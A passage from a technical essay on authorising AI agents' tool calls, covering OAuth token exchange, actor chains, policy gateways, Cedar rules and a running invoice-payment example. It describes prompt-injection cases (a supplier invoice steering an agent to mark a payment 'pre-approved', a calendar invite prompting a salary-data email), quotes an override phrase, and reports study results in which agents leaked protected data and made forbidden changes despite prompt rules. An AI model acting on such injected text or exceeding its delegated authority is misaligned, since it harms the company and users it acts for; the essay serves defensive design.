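4. The grant has not expired.
5. The client identifier in the grant matches the application that has just authenticated itself, so an application can't use a grant made out to another one.
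6. The subject identifier belongs to the issuer and, where several companies share an issuer, to the right company. Two companies may each have a `clerk-0382`.

Some systems identify users by a different identifier, one that comes from an older sign-on arrangement. The server may use that identifier only if its own configuration links the identifier to the issuer that signed the grant. Otherwise, one company's identity provider could sign a grant that names another company's employee.

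Parecki and colleagues also recommend that the grant include an email address, the vendor's own identifier for the user, or both. The vendor's identifier looks safer for payments, because a company may reassign a former employee's address to a successor. If the server finds no account for the user, the draft lets it create one from the information in the grant, where policy permits. This is convenient for a chat service, but in an accounting system, an account created this way should start without permission to make payments.

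After these checks the vendor can issue the access token, and the accounting system can apply the €5,000 limit when the payment call arrives.

### A token is for one server

In the original invoice example, a separate tool server stood between the agent and the accounting system. The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol forbids the tool server from forwarding the token it received from the client, although that would be the simplest way to identify the clerk to the accounting system. When a client requests a token, it must state which server the token is for, and a server must check that each token it receives was issued for its own use.

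If the accounting system accepted forwarded tokens, every tool server that the clerk's agent talks to could pay invoices in her name. Even a weather server could present the token it received from the agent to the accounting system. Checking each token's audience prevents this, because the accounting system would find the weather server's name in the token and refuse it.

The ban doesn't specify which identity the tool server should use instead. The server can exchange the clerk's token for a new one addressed to the accounting system, which preserves her identity. It can also use its own service credential, as it did with invoice 4417. That payment could have followed all of these token rules. The tool server could have checked the audience correctly, never forwarded the clerk's token, and still made the agent a confused deputy.

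Many servers don't check on whose authority an agent is acting. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorisation optional. A server that ran on the user's own machine and exchanged messages directly with the client took its credentials from the local environment, so whoever configured the machine determined the authority of every call. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites measurements by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote servers, more than 40% of which offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

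### Chains of actors

When the tool server exchanges the clerk's token for one that the accounting system will accept, the tool server becomes the current actor. The agent moves one level down:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk-0382",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-tool-server",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "https://accounting.company.example",
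  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1791381900
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the party that presents the token, and each nested `act` identifies an earlier party. Jones and colleagues require the recipient to base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only".

Under this rule, the accounting system may apply the clerk's limit but not the agent's €10,000 cap, even though the agent's name is in the token. A plausible reason for the rule is that a system may have no information about a service three steps back and no agreed way to judge it. The company can instead enforce the cap at the tool server, because the agent is the current actor in the token received there. Or the authorisation server can write the cap into a top-level claim during the second exchange, provided that the accounting system can process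 that claim.

The same chain gets longer when agents hand work to each other. Suppose the clerk's assistant passes the invoice to a payments agent, along with its own token, unchanged. If that token also covers her email and supplier records, the payments agent can read the email and edit the records. Authority shouldn't widen at these handovers either, and Madhira adds that revoking one grant must cancel every grant that descends from it.

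With token exchange, the authorisation server can give the payments agent a smaller scope than the assistant had, but the exchange doesn't require this, so the server's policy has to provide for it. Cancelling later grants also depends on each company's implementation. In Cross App Access, an agent can't reuse a grant with a different vendor's authorisation server further down the chain and may need a new grant, which gives the identity provider another chance to refuse.

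Recent drafts try to fill some of these gaps. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and validating the path of a delegation. They propose six profiles that differ in how much of the path a recipient can see. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors, including each actor's entity type, across different kinds of token. Both drafts are proposals by individuals, and companies can't yet expect two vendors' products to handle a delegation chain the same way.

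### How agent frameworks handle delegation

Dantuluri and Sundi examined how much of this the common tools for building agents provide. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask whether the agent can then exceed its delegated authority. Their four threats are a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquires rights beyond its task, and a compromised sub-agent with more authority than it needs.

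| System | How they examined it | What it provides by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent in place of a model | No limits on delegated authority |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that executes tools | No limits on delegated authority |
| Model Context Protocol, July 2026 authorisation rules | Read the specification | Some: tokens for one server only, short lifetimes and checks outside the model, but no narrowing at each handover and no record of a chain of agents |

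None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add the missing checks. The finding therefore applies only where they haven't. It is fairly solid for these versions, since anyone can inspect the same code, but it doesn't show how many companies run agents without such checks.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools. At each handover, it issues a new token that grants no more access than the last, expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take any of the 8,100 actions when one broad token was passed along unchanged, but with the broker it could take only those in its assigned task, an average of 1.5.

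The size of that gap depends on how Dantuluri and Sundi set up the simulation, because a token that covers everything gives access to everything. They acknowledge this and put more weight on the fact that the sub-agent's reach no longer grows with the environment. They also found that an attacker who could impersonate the agent that owned a stolen token was able to use it, so the protection is only as good as the authentication of each agent.

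The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, which is negligible compared with the time a model needs to write a call. A check across a real network would take longer. They didn't test the broker with a live model or connect it to any of the frameworks, and they haven't released it. Their company, VotalAI, sells a product in this field. I take the experiment as evidence that narrowing tokens at each handover is feasible and takes little computation, but it doesn't measure how well this works in a company.

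### When the subject is missing

The business system should refuse a call that has no token for a person, or whose token fails a check. The only exception is a call from a registered service identity that has its own limits and a named owner in the company who is responsible for what the service does.

The company has to register such a service before the call arrives, and the service should never be a fallback for a person's failed login. If the accounting system switched to a service account whenever a user's token had expired, the clerk could pay invoice 4417, which her own permissions don't allow, by waiting until 14:06.

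A developer might try to identify who requested a payment by adding a `requested_by` field to the inputs of `pay_invoice`. The model would fill it in from the conversation, which includes the supplier's invoice. If the invoice is addressed to the finance director, the model might enter her name by mistake. An attacker could also plant her name. In either case, the accounting system would receive a plausible name but no evidence that the director was involved in the payment.

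A signed token differs from a `requested_by` field because neither the model nor the supplier has the key needed to sign it. In Jones and colleagues' examples, the token travels in a web request header, separate from the content, so the host's ordinary code can attach it without the model needing to read or write it. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker accepted none of the 200,000 random or altered tokens they sent it. A sound signature check should achieve this, but no check on a `requested_by` field could.

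The token establishes whose limits apply to the payment. It doesn't prove that the clerk wanted this payment, since the host may attach her token to any call the model writes while she is logged in.

User identifiers can still be useful as ordinary inputs. If the clerk asks for all invoices that a colleague submitted, the model has to include the colleague's name in the search. The accounting system should treat the name as a search term and use the token to decide which results the clerk may see.

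### Scheduled jobs

Some services run with no user present, such as an overnight payment run. For these background services, the Model Context Protocol recommends an extension based on OAuth client credentials, in which the program authenticates as itself. The service is then its own subject, so neither delegation nor impersonation is involved.

This satisfies the rule on missing subjects if the service has an owner and suitable limits. In Madhira's example, an agent may place single orders of up to $2,000, but no more than $50,000 worth in a week. As with the repeated refunds, some system has to track the weekly total.

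A scheduled job can also let someone get around a personal limit. If the night run may pay up to €20,000 and the clerk can add any invoice to it, she can have invoice 4417 paid by the next morning. The run should therefore include only invoices that someone with a sufficient limit has released, and the accounting system should check for that release in its own records, not in a note from the agent.

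The alternative is to run the job on the clerk's stored authority. OAuth has refresh tokens for this, which a program can use to get new access tokens while the user is away. Jones and colleagues expect token exchange to issue them rarely, but allow them for work done in the user's absence. The clerk's limit then applies at night too, but the job should stop if she leaves the company or moves to another department.

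Cross App Access handles the closure of a clerk's account fairly well. The accounting vendor's server should not issue refresh tokens, so once the grant has expired, the agent has to ask the company's identity provider for another. The identity provider can refuse if the account has been closed, although an access token that the agent already holds may still work until it expires.

An agent may need more rights partway through a long task. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that under the July specification, a client asking for additional OAuth scopes should keep the ones it requested before. An agent that begins a month-end review by reading invoices, and later asks to make payments, can end up with a token for both. This spares the user repeated logins, but the agent's authority grows as the task goes on, and so does the amount of outside text it has read. A company can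 limit the damage by giving the payment step a separate, short-lived token for the accounting system.

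## Who decides whether the operation may go ahead, and where must the check run?

A token that identifies the clerk and the agent lets the accounting system apply her €5,000 limit to invoice 4417. Other rules could also apply to the payment. The accounting department may not want any agent to pay more than €20,000, whoever asks. The team that built the invoice agent may want to limit it to smaller sums at first. And the clerk may have the right to pay hundreds of invoices, but she asked the agent to pay only one.

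### Who decides what

Each of these rules has a different owner.

| Party | What it decides | Rule in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators of the business system | What each person may do, and what state a record must be in | The clerk may release up to €5,000; nobody may pay an invoice twice |
| The data owner, here the accounting department | The most that any agent may do (the owner policy) | No agent may pay more than €20,000 |
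| The agent's builder | What this agent may do within that maximum (the agent policy) | The invoice agent may pay no more than €10,000 |
| The user | The task for which the agent may use her authority (the delegation) | Pay invoice 4417 |

In a small company, one person may fill several of these roles. Keeping the rules separate is still useful because they change at different times. The clerk's limit changes when she is promoted, while the agent's cap might change after its builders have seen a few months of payments go well.

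Business systems usually express people's rights as roles. Surapani and colleagues consider roles too coarse for authorising individual agent calls, because a "support assistant" should have different permissions depending on the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. A system can also check attributes, such as the amount or the time of day, and relationships, such as who manages whom. But an attribute is only as reliable as its source. If a rule depends on the purpose of a payment and the agent supplies that purpose, the rule relies on text from the model it is supposed to control.

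### Why the business system's own check is not enough

An accounting system that receives the clerk's identity and enforces her limit would have stopped the €12,400 payment. It would not stop an agent that misreads "pay the open invoice from this supplier" and pays all thirty of the supplier's open invoices, each for less than €5,000. Another check is needed because the clerk has the right to make every one of those payments, and the accounting system has no record of what she asked for.

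The same gap exists for reading. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise the issues in one engineering project, using a credential that can read many projects. The issue tracker lets the agent read any of them, though the task involves only one. A person with the same access would open records one at a time and choose what to copy elsewhere, but an agent can read every record it can access and put all of the text into the model's context. Because the business system checks only what the credential may do, a separate check has to decide what this agent should do for this task.

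Oracle's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* presents a prototype that separates these checks. A user who may both read and delete files in the company's storage asks an agent for this month's sales report. The prototype records the request together with the user's verified identity and a time limit, and the agent can't change it afterwards. Suppose the agent then attempts three actions:

| Action | Does it match the task? | Does company policy allow it? | Result |
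|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sales report | Yes | Yes | Goes to the storage service, which applies its own permissions |
| Delete the sales report | No | Not needed | Blocked, although the user could delete the file herself |
| Read another team's private report | Plausibly, since it is a report | No | Blocked |

Neither check relies on the other being right, so the company policy still applies when a task description is too broad. Oracle offers the prototype as a demonstration, not a product.

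The user's delegation is the hardest of the four decisions to turn into a rule, because the user gives it as an ordinary sentence. Some component has to translate "Pay invoice 4417" into permitted operations and records. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the agent's own model does this, a manipulated prompt could lead the model to write itself a broader permission. They suggest pre-approved templates for common tasks as one way to avoid this. A template for paying one invoice could take the invoice number from a form the clerk fills in. Templates are less flexible, which seems acceptable for payments but might be too restrictive for open-ended research.

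### Combining the policies so that only the owner can grant

A company with several policies in force also needs a rule for combining them. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses a common one for access to the agents it hosts. A call is allowed if either the caller's policy or the agent's policy allows it and neither denies it. This works if the company trusts both policy writers to grant access. But under the same rule, the builder of the invoice agent could give it permission to make payments that the accounting department had never agreed to.

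Millstone and colleagues, who work at the software company Redpanda, propose a stricter rule as part of a design called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. It places a checkpoint between the agent and the business system, through which every call and every response must pass. The decision on a call works as follows:

1. The call starts out denied.
2. If a rule in the owner policy permits it, the call becomes eligible to proceed. The agent policy can't make it eligible.
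3. Rules in either policy can then tighten the result to a hold or a denial.
4. If the result is still "permit", the checkpoint sends the call on with the credential for the business system, which the agent never receives.

To write the rule in two lines, let O be the owner policy, A the agent policy and C the credential. Reach(X) is the set of exchanges that X allows, where an exchange consists of an operation, its inputs and the data returned to the agent.

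```
Reach(O with A)  ⊆  Reach(O)
what runs        ∈  Reach(C) ∩ Reach(O with A)
```

The first line means that the two policies together never allow the agent more than the owner policy alone does. Under the second, an exchange can take place only if the credential's rights and the combined policies both allow it.

Releasing a held payment at the checkpoint works only if the accounting system's own rules recognise the release. Suppose the checkpoint holds invoice 4417, the finance manager releases it, and the call goes to the accounting system with the clerk's token. The system would still reject the payment, because the clerk's limit is still €5,000.

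### Why another restriction cannot widen access

The proof of the first line relies on how the checkpoint combines rules. To reach a decision, the checkpoint ranks the outcomes from lowest to highest as deny, hold and permit, and takes the lowest that applies. Once an owner rule has permitted a call, a further restriction can only leave the outcome unchanged or lower it.

Requests for data work in a similar way. Suppose the owner policy lets agents list open invoices and see each one's supplier, amount and bank account. The agent policy further limits this agent to the marketing department's invoices, at most 100 at a time, and to only the supplier and amount for each.

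| Part of the request | Owner policy | Agent policy | Combined by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which invoices | Open | Marketing | AND | Open and marketing |
| How many | n | 100 | The smaller number | min(n, 100) |
| Which fields | Supplier, amount, bank account | Supplier, amount | The overlap | Supplier, amount |

Combining restrictions never permits more than any one of them alone. An invoice that is open and belongs to marketing is still an open invoice, min(n, 100) is never more than n, and the overlap of two lists contains only items that are in both. The order of the restrictions doesn't change the result, so an administrator can add a new one anywhere in the file.

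The proof doesn't cover new permit rules. Within one policy, a call needs only one matching permit, so a second permit in the owner policy can widen access, as its author presumably intends. The proof also doesn't cover software that searches free text for secrets and masks them, because such software can miss some.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and a company could get any of them wrong.

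- **The platform supplies the agent's identity, outside the call's arguments.** If an agent could choose its own name, it could shed its agent policy and act with everything the owner policy allows.
- **Every call and every complete response goes through the checkpoint.** The checkpoint also has to translate each call into an operation and a record that the policies can test, and it must refuse calls that it can't translate.
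- **Denial is the default.** A call without a matching owner permit fails, and so does a call for which the checkpoint can't establish the identity or load the policy.
- **Added conditions really do narrow a query.** Suppose an agent asks for invoices that are "overdue OR disputed", and the checkpoint appends "AND marketing". Without brackets, many query languages would return every overdue invoice in the company, plus marketing's disputed ones. The checkpoint must refuse the query if it can't join the conditions safely.

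Redpanda also tested the design with four language models, but the claim that restrictions never widen access rests on the proof. The proof doesn't protect a company that sets the wrong maximum. If someone in accounting types 200,000 instead of 20,000, the checkpoint will enforce a limit of €200,000.

### Invoice 4417 under a written policy

The two policies for the invoice agent can be written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation rules. Cedar itself returns only allow or deny. Lines beginning with `@` are annotations in the style of Millstone and colleagues' design, and they turn a permit into a hold. Amounts are in whole euros.

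```
// OWNER POLICY (accounting department)
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource is Invoice)
when { resource.total <= context.requester_limit };

@transform("defer")
@approver("finance_manager")
@defer_timeout("86400")
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource is Invoice)
when { resource.total > context.requester_limit };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource is Invoice)
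when {
  resource.total > 20000 ||
  resource.status != "open" ||
  context.amount != resource.total
};

// AGENT POLICY (builders of the invoice agent)
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource is Invoice)
when { resource.total > 10000 };
```

The first rule permits payments within the requester's limit. The second holds larger payments for the finance manager, and the hold becomes a denial after one day (86,400 seconds). The owner's `forbid` rule sets the €20,000 maximum and blocks payments on invoices that aren't open. In Cedar, a matching `forbid` always overrides a `permit`.

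Only `context.amount` comes from the model. The checkpoint reads the requester's limit from the clerk's account, and the invoice's total and status from the accounting system. Because the amount in the call must equal the total on record, the model can't get invoice 4417 under the limit by splitting it into three payments.

The finance director in this table has a limit of €50,000.

| Request | Owner policy alone | With the agent policy |
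|---|---|---|
| Clerk, an invoice for €3,200 | Permit | Permit |
| Clerk, an invoice for €7,500 | Hold | Hold |
| Clerk, invoice 4417 (€12,400) | Hold | Deny |
| Finance director, invoice 4417 | Permit | Deny |
| Finance director, an invoice for €25,000 | Deny | Deny |

If the builders raise their cap to €30,000, the clerk's request for invoice 4417 is held again and the director's is permitted. The €25,000 invoice is still denied, even if the agent policy has a `permit` rule for it.

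These policies don't include the clerk's task. If she asks the agent to pay invoice 4417 and it tries to pay invoice 4418, which is for €3,200, both policies permit the payment. To prevent this, the host could pass on the invoice number from the clerk's form, and the owner policy could require the call to match it. Whether that is possible depends on where the check runs and what information reaches it.

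### Inside the agent, at a gateway or in the business system

A company can check a call in the software that runs the agent, at a gateway that carries the agent's calls to other systems, or in the business system itself.

| Placement | Information available | How a call can avoid the check | Who maintains the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The user's request, the steps so far and, if the framework tracks it, the source of each input | A sub-agent or script calls the tool directly | The agent's developers, separately for each framework |
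| Gateway | The tool, its inputs and the claims in the token | Any other route to the business system | A central security or compliance team, with the data owners |
| Business system | The current record, the person's rights and activity from every other channel | A shared credential hides the person; another program writes straight to the database | The system's vendor and its administrators |

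Surapani and colleagues distinguish six placements and find a trade-off between them. A check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to stop a call, while a check close to the data has the opposite problem. (Another of their six is the sandbox, which limits the files and programs an agent can touch. A sandbox can stop a command that would erase a disk, but it can't determine whether an email is part of the user's task.)

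They illustrate the trade-off with the calendar assistant that proposes to email its user's salary information to an outside address. The outcome depends on where the check runs.

- **A guard next to the model** receives the tool's name and the arguments, and it can block the email. Unless another component tells it so, it has no information that the arguments came from the invitation. It also does nothing if a sub-agent calls the email tool by another route.
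- **A wrapper around the email tool** reliably receives the recipient's address and can enforce a rule that allows internal recipients only. But it can't distinguish this email from an external one that the user did ask for.
- **A gateway in front of the email service** receives a valid token and an external address. Without information about what the user delegated, it has to refuse every external email or let this one through.
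- **A guard that supervises the agent's whole run** can trace the arguments back to the invitation and refuse for that reason.
- **A check in the email service** is the only one that is certain to apply to a call that went around all the others.

Surapani and colleagues conclude that a company needs several of these checks together. Their conclusion depends on which facts reach which component, which is easy to verify for a particular system. Their checklist for new deployments includes a useful test of whether a payment made after the agent reads untrusted content has to pass a check that the reading alone would not have passed. They want the answer backed by evidence, such as a policy file, a log extract or a test result.

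For payments, the accounting system has to make the final check on the invoice's status. Suppose the gateway looks up invoice 4417 and finds it open. A second later a colleague pays it in the accounting software, and a second after that the agent's call arrives. The gateway's information is now out of date, so only the accounting system can prevent a double payment, by checking the status when it posts the payment.

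A database can check a permission in microseconds, but Surapani and colleagues estimate that a decision that considers the task, the delegation and the source of the arguments may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds per check, a job with a hundred calls would take 20 seconds longer. A company could run the full check on payments and a lighter one on harmless look-ups, but an attacker would then try to disguise a payment as a look-up.

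Another difficulty is that the operators of tool servers have to build detailed checks, while much of the benefit goes to the companies whose agents use the servers. Surapani and colleagues compare this to the slow spread of email authentication. They add that developers tend to bypass a controlled route if it is harder to use than an uncontrolled one. This is a serious problem for a gateway, because it can check only the requests that pass through it.

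### AgentCore Policy, a check at the gateway

Amazon sells a check of this kind, and its documentation shows what a gateway can and can't do. AWS made it available to all customers in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Security and compliance teams can write rules about tools and their inputs without changing the agent's code.

The rules are Cedar policies in a policy engine, which the company connects to a gateway. The gateway intercepts each tool call and requests a decision from the engine. The engine allows a call only if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does, so an engine without any policies denies every call, as AWS points out.

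AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* sets up a refund tool with one rule, which permits calls to the tool through one gateway if the amount is below $1,000. A test call for a $500 refund succeeds, and one for $2,000 fails. To keep the tutorial simple, AWS switches off the gateway's check on who is calling, and it tells customers to use proper authorisation in production. Without that check, anybody who has the gateway's address can issue refunds of $999, because the rule accepts any caller.

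Policies can also check who the user is. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that conditions can refer to the tool's parameters and to the user's OAuth token. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a reprint of an AWS post, gives a medical example. A patient's agent may fetch a record only if the patient number in the call matches the one in the user's token. With `adult-patient-001` signed in, the gateway allowed a call for that patient's record and refused one for `pediatric-patient-001`. A parent who asked for a child's vaccination record would presumably also be refused. An exception for parents would require information about who each child's guardian is, which is more likely to be in the hospital's records than in a token.

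AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that uses both kinds of input. The rule allows a bulk discount if the customer has platinum status and orders at least 50 items. The status comes from the token, so the model can't alter it. The quantity comes from the model's call, and the policy can check whether it is at least 50 but not whether it is correct. If the model writes 50 for an order of five, the retailer's order system has to catch the mistake. The payment policy above avoids this problem because its checkpoint looks up the invoice, while the conditions AWS describes mainly use the token and the call.

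The gateway also leaves tools off an agent's list if the policies would always deny them. Hiding a tool doesn't protect it, but the gateway still checks any call to it against the policies.

A newer policy language, Dogwood, adds rules that depend on earlier events. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a rule can require an approval before a transfer, block an action after a set number of uses or keep a running total under a budget. This would catch an agent that issues ten $49 refunds in one session. But the rules cover only events in the same session, so ten refunds in ten sessions would seem to pass. The company still needs a limit in the billing system, where all the refunds end up.

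These checks protect the company only if the policy engine is set to block calls and the agent can't bypass the gateway. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* lists two modes, `LOG_ONLY` for testing and `ENFORCE` for blocking calls. AWS recommends testing in `LOG_ONLY` first to avoid refusing legitimate work, but the team must then switch to `ENFORCE`, because `LOG_ONLY` records forbidden payments without stopping them. Enforcement also covers only the tool traffic that goes through the gateway, although AWS describes the gateway as a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent. If the invoice agent has its own credential for the accounting system, it can call that system directly. The gateway should therefore be the only component on the agents' side with that credential.

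Millstone and colleagues observe that AgentCore Policy, as documented, has no two-tier rule under which agent policies can only narrow an owner policy, and that it can't remove selected records from a response. Redpanda has a competing design, but the point about the two tiers appears to be correct. If accounting and the agent's builders both write policies for one engine, a permit from either group can grant access. A company could get close to the two-tier rule by letting the builders write only `forbid` policies, which can never grant access.

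### When the same rule exists in two places

Running checks in several places can create several copies of a rule, and the copies can stop matching. The clerk's limit is in the accounting system. If the gateway's policy also allows accounts clerks to pay up to €5,000, somebody has to update both whenever the limit changes.

How much harm a stale copy does depends on the credential.

| What happened | The accounting system receives the clerk's token | The accounting system receives a service credential that may pay anything |
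|---|---|---|
| Accounting lowers her limit to €2,000; the gateway still has €5,000 | It refuses a €3,000 payment | The €3,000 payment goes through |
| Accounting raises her limit to €8,000; the gateway still has €5,000 | The gateway stops a €6,000 payment that she is entitled to make | The same |

With the clerk's token, both mistakes lead to a refusal, because a payment has to satisfy both systems. The clerk will probably complain when the gateway stops her €6,000 payment, and then somebody will fix the policy. With the service credential, only the gateway's copy of the rules applies, and it may be out of date without anyone noticing. Duplicate rules are therefore a much better safeguard when the person's identity reaches the business system.

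The better solution is for the gateway to look up the clerk's limit in the accounting system when a call arrives, as the written policy above assumes, instead of keeping a copy. It can refuse the call if the accounting system doesn't respond. This makes each decision slower, and the gateway can't approve these calls while the accounting system is down. Many rules about agents don't exist in the accounting system, so keeping them in the gateway creates no duplicate. For example, a €10,000 cap on the invoice agent exists only in the gateway if the accounting software doesn't distinguish agents from people.

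AWS replies that the usual alternative to a gateway, writing the rules into the code of each agent and tool, produces even more copies and makes them hard to audit. A company with twenty agents would have to find and change the payment rule in up to twenty programs. AWS has a product to sell, but the argument is sound for a company with many agents. Suppose instead that a company has one agent, and its accounting software can identify both the agent and its user. I expect rules in the accounting software alone would then be simpler and about as safe, provided something still checks the task.

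Software can also show what a policy change does. AWS gives an example in which a rule allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An administrator then limits the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The policy is now longer and may look stricter, but it allows more. An order of 73 limited-edition items, for example, now gets the discount. A tool called Cedar Analysis compares the two versions mathematically and reports that the new one is more permissive. AgentCore also uses this kind of analysis to reject faulty policies, although customers can tell it to ignore the findings.

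Cedar Analysis helps with changes to Cedar policies, but it can't compare a Cedar policy with the role settings in a vendor's accounting software. To compare them, a company could send test payments through both systems after every change, such as one just below each limit and one just above it.

The meaning of a field can also change. Suppose the accounting vendor changes the unit of the amount in `pay_invoice` from cents to euros, and the gateway's policy still has a limit of 500,000, which used to mean €5,000. The policy now allows payments of up to €500,000, although nobody has edited it. Millstone and colleagues therefore treat the description of a tool's fields as part of the security system. They want it to have a named owner, change together with the policies, and be reviewed whenever the business system changes.

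Rules for responses are harder to keep up to date because most tools don't declare what they return. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which only 234 declared an output format. If a tool doesn't declare one, someone at the company has to write it before a gateway can use it to remove bank details from the tool's responses, and that format may stop matching after the tool's next update. For inputs, Redpanda's own production system generates part of the tool description from the policy, so a cap on payments also appears in the schema that the agent receives, and nobody has to maintain the cap twice.

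## Why must text written by the model not change a policy decision?

The amount was the only value in the written policy for invoice 4417 that came from the model. A developer should not rely on the model for more, for example by adding a `risk_level` field to the payment call and skipping a check whenever the model fills in "low". The argument against doing so has four steps.

1. The model takes in the clerk's request and the supplier's invoice as one sequence of text, with no firm line between instructions and data.
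2. Anything it writes may therefore derive from any of that text. If a call contains the reason "pre-approved", the word may come from the clerk, from a company rule or from the supplier, and the accounting system receives the same characters in each case. The same applies to a claim that a payment is urgent.
3. A rule in the prompt depends on the model that may have been misled. Millstone and colleagues point out that a successful injection can change how the model applies the rule as well as what it tries to do. They also cite tests by Cartagena and Teixeira in which a model's refusal in words did not reliably predict whether it would make the forbidden tool call.
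4. The same call can occur without an attacker. The model might confuse invoice 4417 with 4471, or take last month's approval for this month's. A filter for malicious text finds nothing here, because nobody wrote any.

Some researchers have tried to prove that no model can guarantee compliance. Millstone and colleagues read two such proofs narrowly and note that neither shows a particular attack to be undetectable. The argument above doesn't depend on such a proof, because it assumes only that the model is sometimes wrong and that the business system can't detect when.

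### A freeze that exists only in a conversation

Suppose that on Monday the finance director tells an agent, "No payments until the auditors leave on Friday." The agent may well comply all week, but the instruction exists only in that conversation, so the clerk's agent and the overnight payment run never receive it. If the conversation gets long, the host may shorten it and lose the instruction. An email on Wednesday claiming that the auditors left early might also lead the model to start paying again.

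The accounting department could add a rule to its policy instead:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource is Invoice)
when { context.payments_frozen };
```

The checkpoint reads `payments_frozen` from a setting that only the finance team can change. While the setting is on, the checkpoint refuses every agent behind it, whatever the agent's conversation contains. The director may still want to tell the agent about the freeze so that it doesn't plan work that will fail.

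### Which parts of a call a policy can use

The model's text does affect the decision in one way, because a call to pay €3,200 gets a different answer from a call to pay €12,400. This is safe as long as the accounting system pays the amount in the call. If the model writes 3,200, the supplier receives €3,200, so a false amount can't get a larger payment past the limit.

By contrast, the accounting system doesn't use `risk_level` when it makes the payment, so a false value of "low" makes the checks lighter without changing the payment.

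For each field that a policy uses, a developer can therefore ask whether the business system will act on the same value that the policy checked. Even the amount fails this test if the accounting system always pays the total on record. The model could then write 1 as the amount and the system would still pay €12,400, so the written policy requires the amount to match the total on record.

The same reasoning divides up the four decisions that invoice 4417 requires.

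| Decision | What the model may supply | Who decides | What goes wrong if the model's text decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The operation, invoice and amount that it proposes | The policy owners and the accounting system, from the clerk's rights and the task she set | "Pay invoice 4417" becomes "settle this supplier's account", and the agent pays thirty invoices |
| Risk class | The proposed amount and payee, which the checkpoint compares with company records | The accounting department, through its rules | "Low risk" puts a €12,400 payment among those that need no approval |
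| Approval | A request for approval | A person entitled to release the payment | "Pre-approved" takes the place of the finance manager's decision |
| Audit record | A summary, labelled as model output | The systems that decided and acted, which write the record themselves | The log contains the model's claim that the clerk confirmed the total, though she never did |

### "Pre-approved, low risk"

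Suppose the developer of `pay_invoice` has added two optional fields, and the checkpoint skips the finance manager when both contain a reassuring answer. After reading the invoice, the model writes:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "invoice": "4417", "amount": 12400, "currency": "EUR",
    "risk_level": "low", "approval_note": "pre-approved"
  }
}
```

The supplier has in effect chosen how closely its customer checks the bill. A scanner that looks for phrases like "ignore your previous instructions" would not detect this.

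The supplier's sentence may also be true. Perhaps the finance manager agreed in January to a maintenance contract that covers this bill. In that case the company should have a purchase order showing the amount and who approved it, which the checkpoint can look up. The supplier's sentence is unnecessary if that order exists and can't replace it if it doesn't.

The agent can still use the sentence to search for a matching purchase order. The search is an ordinary read that has to pass its own check, and the payment then depends on the company's records.

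### Prompt rules and an outside check compared

Millstone and colleagues tested how much it matters whether rules are in the prompt or outside the model. They built mock versions of Jira, which tracks work on projects, and ServiceNow, which companies use to handle IT requests, and filled them with invented records. They then wrote 71 tasks in 35 groups of related scenarios and gave them to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

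The main comparison was between two arrangements. Both put the same six explicit rules for handling data in the agent's prompt. The second also passed the agent's calls and the responses through a checkpoint with the two-tier policy, under which only the data owner can grant access. Other arrangements had no rules in the prompt, only part of the checkpoint, or a second model that reviewed the agent's messages. There were 17 combinations of model and arrangement. Each was to attempt each of the 71 tasks three times, for a planned total of 71 × 17 × 3 = 3,621 trials.

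Software counted a trial as a failure if any of three things happened:

- protected data reached the model;
- an exact protected value appeared in the agent's final answer;
- a forbidden change took effect in the mock system.

A trial counted as safe and useful only if the agent avoided all three failures and used the expected tools. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also had to find that the agent had done the permitted work without revealing a protected fact through paraphrase.

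| Share of trials, all four agent models | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

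With the prompt rules, the agents' answers revealed much less protected data, but that data reached the models almost as often as before. Forbidden changes fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%. This is consistent with agents reading or acting first and then leaving the protected value out of their answers. With the checkpoint, the few remaining failures were cases where agents worked out protected values from data they were allowed to read.

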